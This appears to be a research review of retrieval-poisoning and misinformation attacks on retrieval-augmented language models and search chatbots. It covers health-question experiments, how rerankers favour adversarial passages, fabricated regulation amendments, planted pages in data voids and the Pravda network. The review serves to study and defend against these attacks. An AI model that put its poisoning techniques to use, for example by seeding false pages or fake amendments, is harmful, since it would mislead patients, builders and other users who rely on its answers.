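| Document in the prompt | General health, GPT-4.1 | General health, GPT-5 | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, GPT-5 |
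|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Harmful | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Rewriter | 60.7% | 55.9% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| Paraphraser | 62.9% | 57.7% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Fact-Inversion | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| FSAP-InterQ | 20.5% | 25.3% | 59.6% | 73.6% |
| FSAP-IntraQ | 6.1% | 6.5% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
| Liar | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

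On general health questions, one ordinary harmful page, not written by an attacker, cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 88.9% to 37.7%. One Liar document cut it to 4.4%. The other four models scored lower still with Liar documents on these questions, between 0.4% and 2.2%.

Two of the six kinds of adversarial document, Rewriter and Paraphraser, were less damaging than the ordinary harmful pages they were based on. GPT-4.1 answered correctly about 60% of the time after reading one. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that this is because the reworked text sounds less natural. Alternatively, the model that reworded the pages may have toned down the false claims. Documents that a language model wrote from scratch misled other models far more than reworded human misinformation did. The Liar documents, which were written without an example to follow, misled them most.

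With a helpful page, every model scored at least 92% on the neutral wording of the general questions, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 70.4% with no document. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions*, which used 150 questions from the same TREC track and no attacker, also found that retrieval helped smaller models most, by up to 30%. A test with only helpful documents would therefore make these models look more alike than they are.

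The figures with no document are much less precise than the others because they come from one answer per question. A single answer moves the general health figure by 3.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's 88.9% runs from 74.1% to 100%, which includes the 98.2% it scored with helpful pages. The drops are too large for chance to explain, but the size of the gain from a helpful page is uncertain. The intervals for the document results are probably too narrow, because their widths match a calculation that treats all 229 answers as independent, although those answers cover only 27 questions.

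Amirshahi and colleagues write that helpful documents consistently improve accuracy over the baseline, but their COVID-19 results include exceptions. With the consistent wording, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 95.3% with no document to 86.0% with a helpful one, and Phi-4's fell from 95.3% to 91.7%. With 22 questions, GPT-5's drop amounts to about two questions, too few to establish that helpful documents do harm. A model that already answers nearly everything correctly has little to gain from them.

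### How the user's wording changes the answer

Without a document, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of general health questions correctly with the consistent wording, 88.9% with the neutral wording and 66.7% with the inconsistent wording. The model was thus much more likely to confirm a wrong answer when the user already believed it. A helpful document nearly removed this effect, raising accuracy on the inconsistent wording to 93.0%. It removed the effect altogether for GPT-5, which scored 98.7% on both the neutral and the inconsistent wording.

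The wording of the question mattered more when the page was harmful. DeepSeek's model, for example, answered 53.1% of the general questions correctly with a harmful page and a consistent wording, but only 22.9% with an inconsistent one. With Liar documents, GPT-4.1 was almost always wrong on these questions, regardless of wording. On COVID-19 questions, a sceptical or well-informed user had more influence. DeepSeek's model resisted Liar documents 51.8% of the time with the consistent wording and 23.3% with the neutral one.

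Amirshahi and colleagues report that, across models and datasets, accuracy is highest for consistent wordings, lower for neutral ones and lowest for inconsistent ones. This holds as a general tendency, but their tables contain many exceptions. With Rewriter documents on COVID-19, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 88.6% on consistent wordings, 83.4% on neutral ones and 91.2% on inconsistent ones. GPT-5 with helpful COVID-19 pages was least accurate on consistent wordings. Tests of a defence should include questions that presuppose the wrong answer, because accuracy on neutral benchmark questions will often be higher than accuracy on these.

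### Why the COVID-19 answers held up better

Without documents, GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on the two sets of questions, at 86.3% for COVID-19 and 88.9% for general health. Harmful pages reduced its accuracy to 70.3% on COVID-19 and 37.7% on general health. The model's COVID-19 answers seem to have been harder to change, even though they were no more accurate without documents.

Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers paid special attention to COVID-19 misinformation when training the models, and that the training data contained many falsehoods about the pandemic. The general set includes remedies that have attracted much less public debate, such as duct tape for warts and toothpaste for pimples. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the documents in the two sets also differ.

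One difference is that the adversarial COVID-19 documents more often failed to argue for the wrong answer, and documents that don't argue for it are unlikely to mislead anyone. When Bigdeli and colleagues had GPT-4o check the FSAP-InterQ documents it had written, 67.9% of those on COVID-19 argued for the wrong answer, compared with 85.2% of those on general health. For documents from a DeepSeek model, the figures were 31.1% and 75.1%.

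For GPT-4o's documents, this explains only a small part of the gap. Suppose that GPT-4.1 answered correctly whenever an FSAP-InterQ document failed to argue for the wrong answer. Its accuracy on the remaining documents would then be

COVID-19: (59.6 − 32.1) / 67.9 ≈ 41%

General health: (20.5 − 14.8) / 85.2 ≈ 7%

and the difference would still be 34 points, compared with 39 before the correction. The human-written harmful pages point the same way, since NIST assessors had confirmed that each of them gave the wrong answer.

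However, the COVID-19 pages are news articles, while the general ones come from the whole web. A news article may report that some people believe in a remedy, while a page that promotes the remedy argues for it throughout. Separating the effect of the topic from that of the document type would require testing news articles on warts or promotional pages on COVID-19. Until then, a developer shouldn't assume that the models' resistance on COVID-19 extends to other prominent health topics.

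### Mixtures of helpful and misleading documents

Amirshahi and colleagues also tested mixtures of two sizes. In the paired test, GPT-4.1 received one helpful document and one harmful or adversarial document, in both orders, with up to ten pairs per question. In the larger test, it received ten passages, eight on one side and two on the other. The table combines the results for Liar documents on general health questions, with the consistent wording.

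| Context | Helpful share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One Liar document | 0% | 1.7% |
| Two helpful passages and eight Liar passages | 20% | 4.35% |
| One helpful document, then one Liar document | 50% | 39.1% |
| One Liar document, then one helpful document | 50% | 45.0% |
| Eight helpful passages and two Liar passages | 80% | 100% |
| One helpful document | 100% | 97.4% |
| No document | – | 92.5% |

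In their abstract, Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that robustness "can be preserved when helpful evidence is also present". Their figures support this where a large majority of the passages are helpful. In the paired test, adding the helpful document to the Liar document corrected many answers, but GPT-4.1 was still less than half as accurate as when it answered from memory with no documents. The result was similar for FSAP-IntraQ documents, with accuracy of 7.4% when they appeared alone and 41.1% or 48.8% when they were paired with a helpful document.

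Helpful passages did little against the strongest attacks when they were in the minority. On general health questions with the inconsistent wording, GPT-4.1 answered none correctly when the pool held two helpful passages and eight Liar or FSAP-IntraQ passages. On COVID-19 questions with the consistent wording, it scored 37.4% with two helpful and eight FSAP-IntraQ passages, below the 55.0% it scored with one FSAP-IntraQ document alone, so the two helpful passages did not offset the additional adversarial ones. Accuracy stayed high with weak attacks, at 93.76% for Rewriter passages on COVID-19 questions, but Rewriter documents had done little damage there to begin with.

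With eight helpful passages and two misleading ones, accuracy was often 100%. On general health questions, it was 100% for every kind of attack with the consistent and neutral wordings, and even with the inconsistent wording GPT-4.1 reached 95.63% against Fact-Inversion passages. These figures are less precise than they look. The percentages for the ten-passage pools are all close to multiples of 1/16 for COVID-19 and 1/23 for general health, so each seems to rest on about 16 or 23 answers. For example, 4.35% is one in 23 and 93.76% is almost exactly 15 in 16. A system that answers all 23 questions correctly could still have a true accuracy as low as about 88% at the 95% confidence level, and for 16 out of 16 the limit is about 83%.

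Another weakness of the ten-passage pools is that the share of helpful passages changed together with their position, because Amirshahi and colleagues always put the eight majority passages first and the two others last. The paired test suggests that position isn't the main cause of the difference between the pools. Accuracy in the pairs was somewhat higher when the helpful document came second. If order works the same way with ten passages as with two, helpful passages at the end of the pool should have had an advantage, but they had almost no effect.

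In all three comparisons for which Amirshahi and colleagues give figures in the text, accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher when the helpful document came second in the pair. They consider the effect of order minimal because the confidence intervals mostly overlap, but overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference of that size. In one of the comparisons, which used FSAP-IntraQ documents on COVID-19, accuracy was 54.9% with the adversarial document alone, 68.3% with the helpful document first and 76.7% with it second. They label this result as neutral, but the 54.9% matches the figure in their table for the consistent wording (55.0%), not the neutral one (39.9%). The mislabelling doesn't affect the conclusion, since for both wordings GPT-4.1 did better with no document.

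The paired results broadly match those on general knowledge, where attacks in the test by Wen and colleagues still succeeded 42% of the time with equal numbers of benign and adversarial texts. To rely on dilution, a defender needs clearly more helpful documents than adversarial ones, and that depends on which documents the ranking selects. Tests of other mixtures outside health advice help show how large the majority has to be.

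### What an ordinary reranker puts in the pool

In a further experiment, Amirshahi and colleagues used a reranker, MonoT5, to choose the passages. MonoT5 is widely used, is based on Google's T5 language model, and was trained to score how relevant a passage is to a question. The researchers split all the helpful, harmful and adversarial documents into overlapping segments of 512 words, and the ten segments that MonoT5 ranked highest for each question became the pool.

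Adversarial segments made up about 92% of the COVID-19 pool and 94% of the general health pool, and helpful segments made up about 5% of each. On general health questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 17.3% with the consistent wording, 13.0% with the neutral wording and 4.3% with the inconsistent wording. The corresponding figures for COVID-19 questions were 43.7%, 24.9% and 24.9%.

The 92% and 94% partly reflect how the experimenters built the collection. Since each helpful page came with six adversarial documents, about 78% of the candidate documents were adversarial before MonoT5 ranked anything:

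| | COVID-19 | General health |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful documents | 193 | 229 |
| Harmful documents | 121 | 175 |
| Adversarial documents | 1,158 | 1,374 |
| Adversarial share of documents | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Adversarial share of the reranked pool | about 92% | about 94% |

Ten documents drawn at random would already include nearly eight adversarial ones. MonoT5 raised the ratio of adversarial to helpful material from six to one among the candidate documents to about 18 to one among the reranked segments. The comparison is approximate because the first ratio counts whole documents and the second counts segments. If the human-written pages were longer than the adversarial ones, they supplied more segments per document, and MonoT5's preference for adversarial text was stronger than these figures suggest.

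Bigdeli and colleagues measured this preference directly. For an adversarial document d and a question q with n helpful pages h₁ to hₙ, they calculated the share of helpful pages that the document outranks:

help-defeat rate(q, d) = (number of helpful pages hᵢ with R(q, d) > R(q, hᵢ)) / n

where R is the reranker's score. Under MonoT5, the FSAP-InterQ documents on general health outranked 97.2% of the helpful pages on average. The three other ranking models they tested, including two based on OpenAI's embeddings, were also easy to fool. Rewriter and Paraphraser documents did much worse, often outranking fewer than half of the helpful pages. The kinds that ranked highest were thus largely the kinds that misled GPT-4.1 most when it read them. A relevance reranker therefore gives no protection by sorting out the dangerous documents, and it may well concentrate them.

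Human-written pages pose a milder version of the same problem. Clarke and colleagues scored each search system in the 2021 track on how closely its ranking matched an ideal ordering of the helpful pages and, separately, of the harmful ones. One team's keyword search scored 0.130 for helpful pages and 0.123 for harmful ones. After the team reranked the results with a medical version of MonoT5, the scores rose to 0.195 and 0.153. The reranker moved up pages that addressed the question, including some that gave the wrong answer. A page that confidently recommends toothpaste for pimples is highly relevant to a question about that treatment. To favour the correct page, a reranker needs a signal other than relevance, such as the credibility of the source.

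Amirshahi and colleagues conclude from the reranked pools that retrieval is the main weak point of such systems. Their evidence shows that MonoT5 cannot compensate for a heavily poisoned set of candidates, but not how often real searches would produce such a set. The attacker had over 50 documents per question, compared with five in PoisonedRAG, and the experiment left out the rest of the billion-page collection, where many other pages on the same subject would have competed for the ten places.

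### Follow-up work and newer models

The models in the Waterloo study date from 2024 and 2025. Two later benchmarks give some reason to doubt that newer models resist false health claims better, although they use different questions and documents. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues tested models on medical questions with misleading follow-ups. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model than any of the Waterloo six, fell from 93.9% to 25.5% when the misleading material resembled retrieved context. Such material did more harm than a direct appeal to authority.

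*Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 10,932 medical questions. Across 11 model configurations, accuracy averaged 71.1% on the plain questions and 38.0% when the prompt included misleading context. Fabrications that read like formal rules were the most damaging. Clinicians who reviewed the models' answers judged that many could cause serious harm. Both benchmarks compare answers with and without misleading material, so they extend the single-document results but provide little evidence about mixtures of helpful and adversarial documents.

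*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026), a master's thesis that returns to the health experiments, concludes that even a single helpful document in an otherwise adversarial pool substantially improves robustness. This holds in the 2025 figures for the pairs, where accuracy against Liar documents rose from 1.7% to 39% or more, but not for the ten-passage pools, where accuracy with two helpful passages was 4.35%.

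The thesis adds a second study, in which five language models judged whether claims were true. One set of claims concerned COVID-19 research and the other came from rumours that journalists had investigated. The models often reversed their verdict when the evidence in the prompt switched between supporting and opposing a claim, and they had trouble keeping a stable verdict when two documents disagreed. Their verdicts also depended on the order of the documents, which makes the small order effect in the health pairs harder to dismiss as chance.

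## Other tests that mix true and false passages

In the ten-passage health pools, eight helpful passages protected GPT-4.1, but two did little against the strongest attacks. Other researchers have tested mixtures of true and false passages on common misconceptions, trivia, building regulations, medicine and law. Where false passages appeared alongside correct ones, models generally gave more wrong answers as the number of false passages rose. None of these tests establishes a share below which false passages are harmless, and in several of them false passages changed many answers even when they were in the minority.

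### Questions the model could already answer

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) measured how often false passages make a model fail questions it had answered correctly without them. The test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 49. Each model then answered again with three passages in the prompt, of which zero to three were false. The prompt included an instruction to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted.

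LLaMA wrote the false passages in a confident, encyclopedic tone and put a subtle but important error in each. In one example, a model answered from memory that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but answered 97 billion when two of the three passages it was given were false.

Yigit-Sert calls the measure the parametric override rate, because a model's own knowledge is stored in its parameters:

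override rate = (questions answered correctly from memory but wrongly with passages) / (questions answered correctly from memory)

The counts in brackets below follow from the published rates. LLaMA's rates fit a total of 48 questions, not 49.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.378 (28 of 74) | 0.417 (20 of 48) |
| 1 | 0.419 (31 of 74) | 0.479 (23 of 48) |
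| 2 | 0.459 (34 of 74) | 0.583 (28 of 48) |
| 3 | 0.568 (42 of 74) | 0.563 (27 of 48) |

In the first row, GPT-4o got 28 of the 74 questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, even with no false passage in the prompt. This is probably mainly because the "clean" passages often didn't contain the answer. Yigit-Sert searched Wikipedia for the question together with its correct answer, took the three best-matching paragraphs and cut each to its first three or four sentences. The selection was automatic, and Yigit-Sert acknowledges that the passages may be noisy or incomplete. An answer that doesn't state the correct fact counts as wrong, even if it states nothing false.

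The confidence ratings support this explanation. Yigit-Sert rated each answer's wording from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.607 points higher on average with three false passages than with none. The maximum score is 2, so its wrong answers with no false passages averaged at most 0.393, which means most were hedged. With three false passages, most were definite. The override rate counts hedged and definite wrong answers equally, so its rise from 0.378 to 0.568 understates how much worse the answers became.

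Chance may also have raised the starting value. A model can get a question right by luck and miss it the next time, and the experiment did not include repeat runs without passages to measure how often that happens.

LLaMA's rate peaks at two false passages and then dips by one question, which is too small a change to show a threshold. The "sharp break" that Yigit-Sert describes at two false passages is only five questions. GPT-4o's largest change, eight questions, comes when no correct passage remains. This may mean that even one correct passage helps, but the numbers are too small to rely on.

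Yigit-Sert also plots accuracy over all 100 questions, including those the models could not answer from memory. GPT-4o's accuracy declines gradually as the share of false passages rises, while LLaMA's drops more steeply at the intermediate mixtures. Cochran's Q test, which compares success on the same questions under several conditions, gives p = 0.004 for GPT-4o and p = 0.0027 for LLaMA. The mixture therefore affected both models' accuracy, but the test does not identify which change in the mixture was responsible.

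Even with three false passages, GPT-4o kept 43% of its correct answers. In the health experiments, a single Liar document did far more damage. The false passages may have been weaker here because a small model wrote them. TruthfulQA's misconceptions are also well known, and models may have learned to resist them specifically.

### Passages written to give the correct answer

An older experiment shows more directly what happens when a passage is true but unhelpful. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, December 2024) compared two kinds of true passage. An "untouched" context is the passage in the original corpus that best matches the question. A "guiding" context is one that a language model writes to lead straight to the correct answer, using the prompt for PoisonedRAG's black-box texts with the correct answer in place of the false one.

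Even untouched contexts could lower accuracy. On Natural Questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 92% of the questions correctly from memory but only 55% with an untouched passage. With the passage, it chose "I don't know" for all the remaining questions, as the prompt instructed when it could not find the answer. Something similar probably explains the high starting values in the TruthfulQA test.

Adding untouched passages also did little to dilute the effect of an adversarial one. When Su and colleagues placed one adversarial passage among a growing number of untouched ones, the scores of all six models stayed nearly flat. This agrees with the results on retrieving more from an existing corpus, which suggest that, in small pools, the number of adversarial passages matters more than their share of the pool.

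Guiding passages worked much better. The main measure was an F1 score, which combines the share of attempted answers that are correct with the share of all questions answered correctly. On Natural Questions, the six models scored between 35% and 60% when given only one adversarial passage, and between 94% and 98% when given only one guiding passage. Su and colleagues then mixed zero to five passages of each kind. Guiding passages consistently offset the adversarial ones, and they helped most when there were many adversarial passages.

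The multiple-choice format probably made recovery easier than it would be in practice, because a model only had to recognise the correct answer. The options were the correct answer, the attacker's answer and "I don't know". Adding an option to declare the context misleading greatly changed some models' scores. With one adversarial passage, it raised GPT-4's score from 35% to 79% but lowered the weaker GPT-3.5's from 49% to 37%.

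A guiding passage must also reach the pool. Su and colleagues added five adversarial passages per question to the corpus and recorded how often at least one was retrieved, then did the same with five guiding passages. The results on Natural Questions for three of their five retrievers were:

| Retriever | Adversarial, ranked first | Guiding, ranked first | Adversarial, in top 10 | Guiding, in top 10 |
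|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 59% | 69% | 94% | 94% |
| DPR-Single | 54% | 75% | 83% | 97% |
| ANCE | 66% | 69% | 89% | 94% |

Su and colleagues suggest that guiding passages may resemble the retrievers' training data more closely than adversarial passages do. That would help a defender, but they apparently added the two kinds of passage to the corpus in separate runs. The results therefore show that each kind can outrank ordinary passages, but not that guiding passages displace adversarial ones.

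Two later tests varied the number of either correct or false documents while holding the other fixed. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes an attack with one adversarial document per question. On biomedical questions, with five documents retrieved, the attack weakened steadily as the number of correct documents in the corpus rose from one to five, but it remained effective. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) kept two correct documents per question and found that performance fell as they raised the number of false ones from one to three.

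Many questions in the full dataset of Wang and colleagues have several correct answers, which also exposes a problem with counting documents. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's birth year could refer to the basketball player, born in 1963, or the professor, born in 1956. If most of the documents concern the player, a system that follows the majority will discard 1956, which is also correct, along with the false answers.

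### Building regulations

Most tests fix the size of the pool, so each additional false passage replaces another passage. LightRAG, by contrast, retrieves both text passages and entries from a graph of linked facts, and the number of sources behind an answer can vary. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, used LightRAG to answer 150 questions about official UK building guidance. Most of the answers depend on an exact value, such as the width of an escape stair.

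For each targeted question, He injected one, three or five passages stating a wrong value. Each passage began with the question, as PoisonedRAG's texts do. He attacked the questions in two groups of 75 and ran every question three times. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. Each of the last two columns gives one percentage per group.

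| Passages injected | Adversarial share of cited references | ASR | Correct value missing from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 22% | 16.0%, 10.7% | 40.4%, 33.8% |
| 3 | about 32% | 17.3%, 15.1% | 49.3%, 46.2% |
| 5 | about 42% | 21.8%, 26.7% | 60.0%, 62.2% |

The attack succeeded more often because the adversarial passages competed more strongly in the context, even though they remained a minority. Better retrieval cannot explain the rise, because every answer already cited the adversarial passage when there was only one. Correct evidence had not disappeared either, since the number of ordinary references per answer grew from about 3.5 to 7 as the number of adversarial ones grew from one to five. Some of the ordinary references probably did not state the correct value, however, so it may have had less support than their number suggests.

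Success rates were low partly because the definition of success was strict. With five adversarial passages, about six in ten answers lacked the correct value, but fewer than half of those counted as successes for the attacker.

The definition of attack success also missed another kind of attack. In three cases, He added a notice of a fabricated 2026 amendment that changed one value. All 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as current. A typical answer gave the genuine stair width of 800 mm as the 2019 requirement and added that an amendment had raised it to 900 mm. Because the answers still contained the genuine value, the attack success rate was zero, but a builder who read them would follow the false rule. As with CorruptRAG, correct passages do little to discredit such a claim.

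### Documents that were once correct

A genuine document can mislead in the same way once its advice is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. It measures how often an outdated document changed an answer that the model got right without it, which is essentially the override rate from the TruthfulQA test.

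On medical questions, one outdated document with a neutral heading overturned 30% of these answers for Llama-3.1-8B and 37% for Qwen2.5-7B. An instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. Developers who add such an instruction to keep answers faithful to their sources therefore also make false sources more effective. GPT-5.5, a newer model from 2026, lost 74 of the 83 medical answers it had known. It lost far fewer on the other subjects, though some of those samples had fewer than 20 questions.

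Ahmed and colleagues also replaced each outdated medical document with a matching current one. All six models in this test then gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions, including nearly all those they had previously got wrong. This is strong evidence that the models could use a correct document, but it does not show that they would follow it over an outdated one, because they never received both at once. Together, the two tests suggest that models tend to follow whichever document they get.

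In another test, the search index contained one current and two outdated documents for each question. Plain dense retrieval gave the model only the top-ranked document, so the ranking determined whether the model received a current or an outdated one. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o gave wrong answers to between 61% and 70% of the medical and legal questions. This is close to the two-thirds expected if the retriever ignored dates and the models followed the document they received. A reranker that also favoured recent documents lowered these error rates by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. When the dates were incorrect, it never selected the current document.

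Dates alone also had little effect on the models' answers. For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and changed only the question's date, from before the guidance changed to after. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in 6 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in at least 47. Models may therefore be more likely to follow correct documents that state what they replace and from what date. An attacker can write the same kind of statement, as He's fabricated amendments show, so the system would still have to establish which one is genuine.

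### What the designs can separate

The four main experiments differ in almost every respect:

| Study | Subject | Models | Mixture | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yigit-Sert | Common misconceptions | GPT-4o, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Three passages, zero to three false | Override rate | 38% to 57% for GPT-4o |
| Su and colleagues | General knowledge | Six models from 2024 | Up to five adversarial and five guiding passages | F1 on multiple choice | Guiding passages consistently offset adversarial ones |
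| He | Building regulations | One model in LightRAG | One to five adversarial passages beside ordinary references | ASR | 16% to 22% and 11% to 27% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Medicine and law | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o | One current and two outdated documents in the index | Wrong answers | 61% to 70% with plain retrieval |

In the TruthfulQA test, each false passage replaces a true one, so nobody can tell whether adding the false passage or removing the true one changed an answer. The health pools have the same limitation. Su and colleagues avoided it by varying the numbers of true and false passages independently. The experiment by He is closer to a real attack, in which the correct documents stay in the corpus and the attacker adds to them.

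### Persuasive passages and repeated ones

All these mixtures are measured by the number of passages, as if each carried the same weight. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested how much the quality of false evidence matters. They gave models false news claims with fabricated evidence and asked for a belief score from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). One language model drafted the evidence, and others reviewed and rewrote it to remove conflicts with well-known facts.

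For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average score was 1.94 with no evidence and 1.72 with the unrevised drafts, so the drafts if anything made it more sceptical. The score rose to 3.57 after one round of rewriting and 3.91 after three. A single item of evidence from the third round raised GPT-5's score by 85.4%, and each further item added less than the one before. The quality of the evidence mattered more than the quantity in this experiment, although Wan and colleagues did not test the evidence alongside true passages.

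*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used real search results to test research agents, which run many searches and then write a report. Adding one misleading document to the results raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from 0% to an average of 54.7%. Adding more misleading documents did not consistently increase that share. The documents' presentation mattered more than their number. Those styled as research papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those styled as social media posts.

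*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) seems to contradict this. A false passage relevant to the question lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, but the passage's rhetorical style and length made little difference. No style changed the odds of an error by more than about a third.

These findings are easier to reconcile if forceful wording is separated from the other things that can make a document persuasive. Wan and colleagues changed what the evidence claimed, by removing details that a model could recognise as false. Zhu and colleagues changed where a document appeared to come from. The health results also fit this distinction, since the Rewriter documents were worded more persuasively than the original pages but misled GPT-4.1 less. A filter that looks for emotional or manipulative language would therefore probably miss the most effective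 documents.

There is also good evidence that how often a claim appears affects whether models accept it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 models with downloadable weights on conflicting claims from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from the less credible sources could reverse that preference, even though repetition adds no new evidence. An attacker might therefore gain from copies of one document as well as from several different ones.

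Additional false passages may matter more when genuine documents contradict them. Wan and colleagues supplied no opposing evidence, and many of the false conclusions in Zhu and colleagues' test concerned invented studies, methods or events, which genuine pages would rarely mention. In those conditions, a second false document may add little to the effect of one convincing one. In the building-regulation test, genuine documents gave the correct values, and each increase in the number of false passages made the attack more successful.

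## Live web search, where correct pages may be missing

In the tests described so far, the experimenters usually made sure that there were correct documents for the model to find, but on the live web there may be none. A subject that reliable sources barely cover is called a data void, a concept from research on search engines. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbots that search the web. A page planted in a data void doesn't have to outrank others on the same subject to enter the retrieval pool, and the model finds nothing to contradict it.

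### Planted pages that assistants repeated

BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters, and ChatGPT and Google repeated it within a day. He had chosen a subject with almost no competition. Google's search-trend graph for it was a flat line, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Some chatbots occasionally noted that the ranking might be a joke. Futurism reports that this seemed to stop after Germain added a line saying the page was not satire, and that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim.

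Germain had also posted a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When he described it to Scientific American, the interviewer searched for the subject, and Google's AI summary named two of the officers he had invented. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to displace him by publishing her own hot-dog ranking with herself in first place, but the assistant kept naming Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and a few blog posts had already repeated his claim, although the BBC article also called it untrue. This is one anecdote, but if he is right, an article that debunks a planted claim can strengthen it.

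The companies told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. On May 15, 2026, Google amended its spam policies to state that they also cover AI-generated answers in its search results. PPC Land notes that the update added no new rules, and Google calls it a clarification of rules it already enforced (Ticong, 2026, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*). The policy gives Google grounds to act against a planted page once it has found one, but it doesn't supply the correct page that was missing.

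Correct pages can also be missing on a widely covered subject. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, describe a televised consumer-protection investigation from March 2026. The investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices when asked to recommend a smart health bracelet. Because Apollo-9 didn't exist, none of the many genuine reviews of fitness trackers warned against it.

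### The Pravda network: missing coverage or deliberate seeding

The best-known dispute about data voids concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread. According to Gizmodo, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "grooming" AI models by flooding the web with falsehoods to get them into training data or search results.

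Alyukov and colleagues tested this explanation in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, all now old models or versions. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard. Three were about broad claims that major news outlets had often debunked, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" The other five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, then coded all 416 answers by hand.

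Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Most of those 34 treated the claim as unverified or tied it to known disinformation, but about a third of the answers that did not endorse it presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports". None of the links appeared in answers to the three broad questions. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all types of question. They appeared only where reliable coverage was thin, which favours the data void explanation.

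The averages combine chatbots with very different results. ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to Pravda, and Grok-2 did so six times. Copilot did so in 28 (35%) of its 80 answers to the ten narrower questions, and users who ask such questions are the ones at risk.

The links also don't explain most of the false answers, since only four of the 21 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the false answers and never linked to Pravda. It may have relied on other websites, on its training data or on no source. The study therefore gives good evidence about when chatbots cite Pravda, but much weaker evidence about why they repeat its claims.

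Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. These choices probably account for much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users see such claims, since both depend on the questions the testers picked.

Those who see deliberate seeding respond with evidence about the network's purpose. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a research group, judged that the network was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. Ridl points to heavy search-engine optimisation of the Pravda sites and to links systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles, which the French agency Viginum documented. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes the network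 as "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models. DFRLab's researchers found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. The material can therefore get into training data, where no filter on retrieved documents can reach it, but its presence in an archive doesn't show that it changed any answers.

Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but doubt that the Pravda network does. They argue that its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the same subject, while a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche stories. This argument is not very strong, because a network that publishes so much will fill many voids without targeting them. NewsGuard counted 3.6 million Pravda articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day.

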